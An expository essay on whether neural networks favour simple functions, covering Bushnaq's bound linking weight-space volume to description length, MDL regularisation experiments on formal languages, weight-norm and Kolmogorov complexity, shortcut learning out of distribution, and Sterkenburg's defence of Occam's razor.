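The post *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* compares a network's weights to a program. If a machine reads programs of exactly T bits and a function needs only k of them, the remaining T − k bits can take any value, so about 2^(T−k) programs compute that function. A program drawn at random computes it with probability about 2^(−k), so simple functions are more likely even without an explicit penalty on length. If weights work like programs, simple functions should fill more of weight space.

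Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derived an error bound that makes the parallel more exact. It applies to a Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform prior over weights and updates after every label. For any reference weights w\* and tolerance ε, the learner's expected total loss on N examples, in bits, is at most

C + N·ε + (expected total loss of w\*).

Here C is −log₂ of the fraction of weight space whose networks agree with w\* to within ε on the log-probability of every label for every possible input. The same kind of bound holds for a learner that averages over programs instead of weights, with program length in place of C. The volume law in singular learning theory uses the average loss over the training distribution. C instead requires agreement on all inputs, so the bound still holds if the inputs change after training begins.

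Bushnaq conjectures that a learner using programs does nearly as well as one using networks, because a program can simulate a network. He thinks the reverse is probably false for arbitrary architectures. An extreme example is a network with one weight for each of N possible inputs, which answers "yes" to an input when its weight is positive. If the prior over weights is symmetric around zero, each of the 2^N possible functions has prior probability exactly 2^(−N). The function that always answers "yes" therefore takes N bits to specify, as many as a function whose answers were chosen by coin toss. A Bayesian learner with this prior assigns "yes" a probability of one half on each new input, however many labels it has seen.

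Simple functions might fill large volumes of weight space in architectures that can run programs, but Bushnaq couldn't prove this even for transformers that write out intermediate steps. A simple function has a large volume only if the unused weights can take any value without disturbing the computation, which is hard to arrange. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a more limited result by Buzaglo and colleagues, which is that in wide feedforward networks, functions that a much narrower network could compute fill disproportionately large regions of weight space.

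Even a proof of equivalence wouldn't establish what trained networks do. *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes*, a post responding to Bushnaq's ideas, objects that gradient descent, which moves locally through weight space, is very different from Bayesian averaging over the whole space.

### Can small weights hide information?

Weight decay penalises large weights, but a small weight can hold a lot of information in its later digits. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* calls this smuggling, and tests a code that counts those digits. The code lists the network's units and connections, then writes each weight as a sign, a numerator and a denominator. The weight 0.1 is 1/10, while the smaller weight 0.02234 is 1,117/50,000, which takes more bits. If the network works equally well with 1/45, a search can switch to that fraction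 and save bits, so weights that tolerate rough values still end up with short codes.

The researchers trained small recurrent networks to predict the next symbol in strings from six formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. They started each search with a network that already gave the correct probabilities. A genetic algorithm then made random changes to a population of networks, including their architecture, and kept those that scored better. It ran with four objectives: description length, an L1 penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights, an L2 penalty on their squares (as in weight decay), and no penalty beyond a limit on network size. The table shows how far the final network's code length for test strings was above the theoretical optimum:

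| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then as many b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Some a's, then as many b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matching brackets, one kind | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matching brackets, two kinds | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

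Description length did best on every task, but partly because of where the search started. For at least three of the languages, the starting network came from an earlier search that also minimised description length, so it is no surprise that the same objective kept it. The nested sums are better evidence, because the researchers built that starting network by hand and the search cut its description from 967 bits to 431 without making its predictions worse. The exact size of the larger gaps means little, because 16 of the 18 networks trained with the other objectives gave some valid symbol a probability of zero, which makes the code length infinite, and the researchers replaced the zeros with a tiny probability.

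With two kinds of brackets, minimizing description length did not produce the exact solution. The search found a network that took 252 fewer bits to describe than the exact one and added only 9 bits to the code for the training strings. Its shorter total makes it the correct choice under the MDL rule, but it was 2 per cent worse on test strings, or about 0.05 bits per string. At that rate, the exact network would probably need a few thousand training strings to give the shorter total. The paper's claim that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations is therefore too strong for small data sets.

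The code length jumps when a fraction changes, so the researchers couldn't minimise it by gradient descent. They used gradient descent with the other objectives on three of the languages, again starting from correct networks. On the language of a's and b's, the code for the weights grew from 274 bits to 5,524 without a penalty, while the test loss rose only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent above the optimum. Most of the added bits probably describe digits that the network doesn't need. A bits-back code would omit these digits, but the fraction code includes them until somebody rounds the weights.

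Smuggling requires weights with arbitrarily fine values. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied networks whose weights all lie on a fixed grid with spacing δ. These networks apply the same layers repeatedly and have unlimited memory, so they can run any program. For complicated functions, the smallest possible sum of absolute weights approaches

δ · K(f) / log₂ K(f).

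A function with a complexity of a million bits needs roughly 50,000 weights of size δ. Each weight's value holds little information, but its position in the network can hold about log₂ K(f) bits. With a fixed grid, penalising the size of the weights is therefore close to penalising program length. The theorem applies only to the best possible network for each function, and Musat found no similar result for random weights. As networks with independently drawn weights grow, either almost none have a small total weight size or almost none produce any output.

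### Short rules outside the training distribution

A short program that fits the training data may be the wrong program. Yang, Li and colleagues give the example of a learner that must recognise strings made of some zeros followed by equally many ones. It trains on every string of up to four digits, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists those two strings can be shorter than a rule that counts, but it rejects every longer string that qualifies. As the training strings get longer, the list grows while the counting rule stays the same length, so the counting rule is eventually shorter.

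In the experiments, a gap in accuracy between the two kinds of model opened quickly once problems needed more working than any in training. With 1.25 to 1.5 times as much working, models that see all the previous working were right 24.5 per cent of the time, and recursive models, which see only the current subproblem, were right 99.3 per cent of the time. With more than five times as much, the figures were 9.7 and 76.4 per cent.

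To find out what had gone wrong, Yang, Li and colleagues planted six misleading clues in the working, each of which matched the answer throughout training. When the clues stopped matching, models given all the working followed them in 70 to 99 per cent of cases. The recursive models had no access to the clues and stayed between 86 and nearly 100 per cent accurate. Yang, Li and colleagues attribute the failures to a preference for short rules, but they didn't measure the description length of any trained model. The results show that training finds shortcuts, but it is still an inference that the shortcuts took fewer bits.

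Hiding the rest of the working is a choice of language, because it gives every rule that uses the hidden text an infinite length. It helped because the researchers knew which text was irrelevant. Hiding the wrong text would have made the correct rule impossible to express.

Bushnaq's bound is consistent with these failures, even though it holds when the inputs change. If the correct rule always gives the right label and takes 1,000 bits to specify, the learner's total loss is at most about 1,000 bits. Each time the learner gives the right label a probability below one half, it adds more than one bit to the loss, so the bound allows nearly 1,000 such mistakes, and all of them could come after the change. The bound also applies only to a learner that keeps updating on the correct labels, which a network with frozen weights doesn't do.

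### Why believe the shorter description?

In Bayesian terms, a description that is 10 bits shorter has a prior probability about 1,000 times higher. If two functions fit the data equally well, the one with the shorter description is still about 1,000 times more probable afterwards. This ratio comes entirely from the prior, so the code length only restates a belief held before seeing the data. Every prior favours simplicity in a weak sense, because probabilities over an infinite list of functions must add up to at most 1 and so have to approach zero along the list. But this doesn't determine which functions come early in the list.

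Grünwald's defence of simple models as a small-sample strategy doesn't require such a belief, because a strategy can be "clever" or "stupid" but not true or false. In the polynomial example, choosing the cubic can give better predictions even if the real curve has degree five, because twenty points are too few to determine the extra coefficients accurately.

In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) looks for a justification of Occam's razor that relies on neither convenience nor an assumption that the world is simple. He gives a means-ends argument that anyone who wants certain guarantees about errors on new data while using a very rich class of rules has to trade fit against simplicity. The method he analyses, structural risk minimisation, divides the rich class into a series of smaller ones and penalises each rule for the capacity of the class it comes from.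 Capacity is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way.

Capacity differs from the number of parameters. Rules of the form sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but infinite capacity, because a suitable α can produce any labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points. The digits of α then store all the labels. Limiting the precision of a weight also limits capacity. If α has only b bits, there are at most 2^b rules, so the capacity can't exceed b.

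The philosopher John Norton objects that a preference for simplicity works only if the chosen ordering matches facts about the subject. Sterkenburg accepts that the strength of the guarantees depends on how one divides up the class, but replies that some benefits don't depend on the truth being simple. With unlimited data, structural risk minimisation approaches the lowest possible error even if the best rule is complicated, while minimising training error alone can fail to. This benefit is rather weak, since convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Sterkenburg also admits that no theorem yet rules out another method with the same guarantees.

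The argument gives less support to short descriptions of individual networks. If every function forms a class of its own, all the classes have the same capacity, and the penalty depends only on the weight somebody assigned to each class beforehand. Sterkenburg quotes the textbook writers Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, who conclude that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". But by the counting argument for random labels, a short description is still evidence that the network has found a real pattern, though only when the network also fits the data well.
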